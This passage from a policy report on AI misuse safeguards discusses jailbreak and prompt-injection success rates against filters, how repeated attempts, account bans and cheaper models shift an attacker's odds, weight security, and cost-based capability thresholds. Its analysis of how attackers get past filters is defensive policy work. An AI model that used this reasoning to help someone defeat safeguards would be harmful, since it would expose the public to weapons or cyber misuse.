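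Developers should also test filters against repeated attempts. OpenAI already does this for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document redirect a model. It estimates that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed in 8.5% of test scenarios with Astra, compared with 27% for its predecessor. A similar figure for jailbreaks would be more informative than the share of single requests that a model refuses.

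### Protecting the weights

None of these safeguards can stop someone who has a copy of the weights. If the model works 1% of the time, 300 attempts give that person a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 1.7% behind the filter and bans in the table. If the model works half the time, having the weights only about doubles the chance, from 47% to nearly 100%. A low success rate is therefore a poor reason to relax weight security.

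Weight security also places little burden on customers. Most of the burden falls on the developer, whose staff may find it harder to move data or install software. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates. For novel weapons, it recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of saved copies of the model and stricter isolation among the measures for Astra. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well such controls work, because developers keep many of the details secret.

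Publishing a model's weights gives them to every potential attacker at once. Open models can be nearly as capable as closed ones. According to Zhang, OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Before publishing weights, a developer should ask what a user could achieve in hundreds or thousands of attempts rather than one.

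### One threshold or an early-warning level

The simplest policy is a single threshold that triggers all the safeguards at once. People can easily check whether a company has followed it, and the company cannot choose only the cheapest measures. But when a model succeeds only occasionally, the company has to choose between taking on the full burden of the safeguards and adding none.

A developer could also set an early-warning level below the full threshold. Once a model shows some success at the dangerous task, the developer could strengthen weight security, monitor accounts for repeated attempts and make it harder for banned users to return. It would wait until the full threshold to add broad filters and restrict access. This order makes sense because the early measures work well against unreliable capabilities and affect fewer legitimate users.

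The early level could apply to any model that succeeds at least once in 100 test attempts. This rule would catch a model with a 3% success rate about 95% of the time, and one with a 1% rate 63% of the time. But lighter safeguards may not be enough when one success could kill thousands of people. In the table, bans alone leave an attacker with a 51% chance of success if the model works 5% of the time.

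Some developers already use or allow for several levels of safeguards. Anthropic says in its policy on automated AI research that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with "less demanding versions" of the safeguards. Anthropic does not say the same about weapons. Zhang gives the example of a lower threshold that limits a model to verified users and a higher one that prevents public release.

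OpenAI applies different levels of safeguards to its GPT-6 models. It rates GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, as High in cybersecurity and gave it the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, rated Critical, has stricter safeguards. It resisted 91.5% of the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol.

Lighter safeguards on a weaker model can backfire if attackers switch to it. Suppose the weaker model succeeds half as often, but its filter lets through twice as many harmful requests. An attacker would then get as many successes from either model and could use whichever was cheaper. Before deciding that one model needs less protection, a company should therefore compare how often attackers would succeed with each model when its safeguards are on.

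An early level can also just trigger preparation. OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Before then, it was planning and running tests as though each new model could reach that level. This barely burdens users, but it protects the public only if the company can switch the safeguards on quickly.

### Thresholds based on cost

A threshold could use the expected cost per success. A cheap model that often fails would then count the same as an expensive one that usually works, if each success cost the same. Anthropic's cost limit for automated AI research is a precedent, although it compares models with employees rather than with attackers.

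A cost threshold can also include the effect of safeguards. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a fraction d of failures lead to a ban, and replacing a banned account costs B, the expected cost per success is c/p + B(1 − p)d/p. The model that succeeded in 1.7% of Irregular's runs cost $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. If 5% of its failures led to a ban and a new account cost $500 in money and time, the cost per success would rise to about $1,670. A model that cost the same per run but succeeded half the time would cost about $33 per success, even with the bans.

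The right limit depends on who the attackers are and what they want. A criminal who expects to steal $1,000 has little reason to spend $1,670, but someone planning a mass killing might spend that much. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice has less than $30,000 available. If one success could cause a catastrophe, a cost well below $30,000 would offer little protection. For biological weapons, the calculation would also have to include laboratory work, which is much harder to price than computing.

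A company can easily manipulate a cost threshold if it can choose the assumptions. It could overestimate the cost of a new account or test the model with inefficient tools, which would make the capability look too expensive to be a threat. Outside evaluators would need to see the costs, the number of successes and the assumptions about attackers.

### Retesting as attempts get cheaper

A model can become more dangerous without becoming more reliable if each attempt gets cheaper. Suppose an attacker has $100, each attempt costs $10, and 1% of attempts succeed. The attacker can make ten attempts, which give about a 10% chance of at least one success. If the cost per attempt falls to a third of that, 30 attempts give a 26% chance, and if it falls to a ninth, 90 attempts give a 60% chance.

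The cost of a success can fall sharply within one model generation. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that a success with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. If costs kept falling at that rate, an early-warning level set at ten times the cost of the full threshold would give about two generations' notice. A company should therefore retest existing models on a regular schedule, and also when prices fall sharply or better tools become available.

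Safeguards need retesting after release, when more people look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing, and in their example the developer has one month to correct a rising risk. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk stayed below the acceptable limit for about three months after the safeguards suddenly failed. A month would be too long if an attacker needed only a few days.

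Retesting can also justify lighter safeguards. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today ordinary scanners detect it, so a jailbroken model that finds it gives an attacker nothing new.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't add new safeguards in response to retesting, so when deciding whether to publish, it has to allow for how cheap attempts may become over the years people will use the model.
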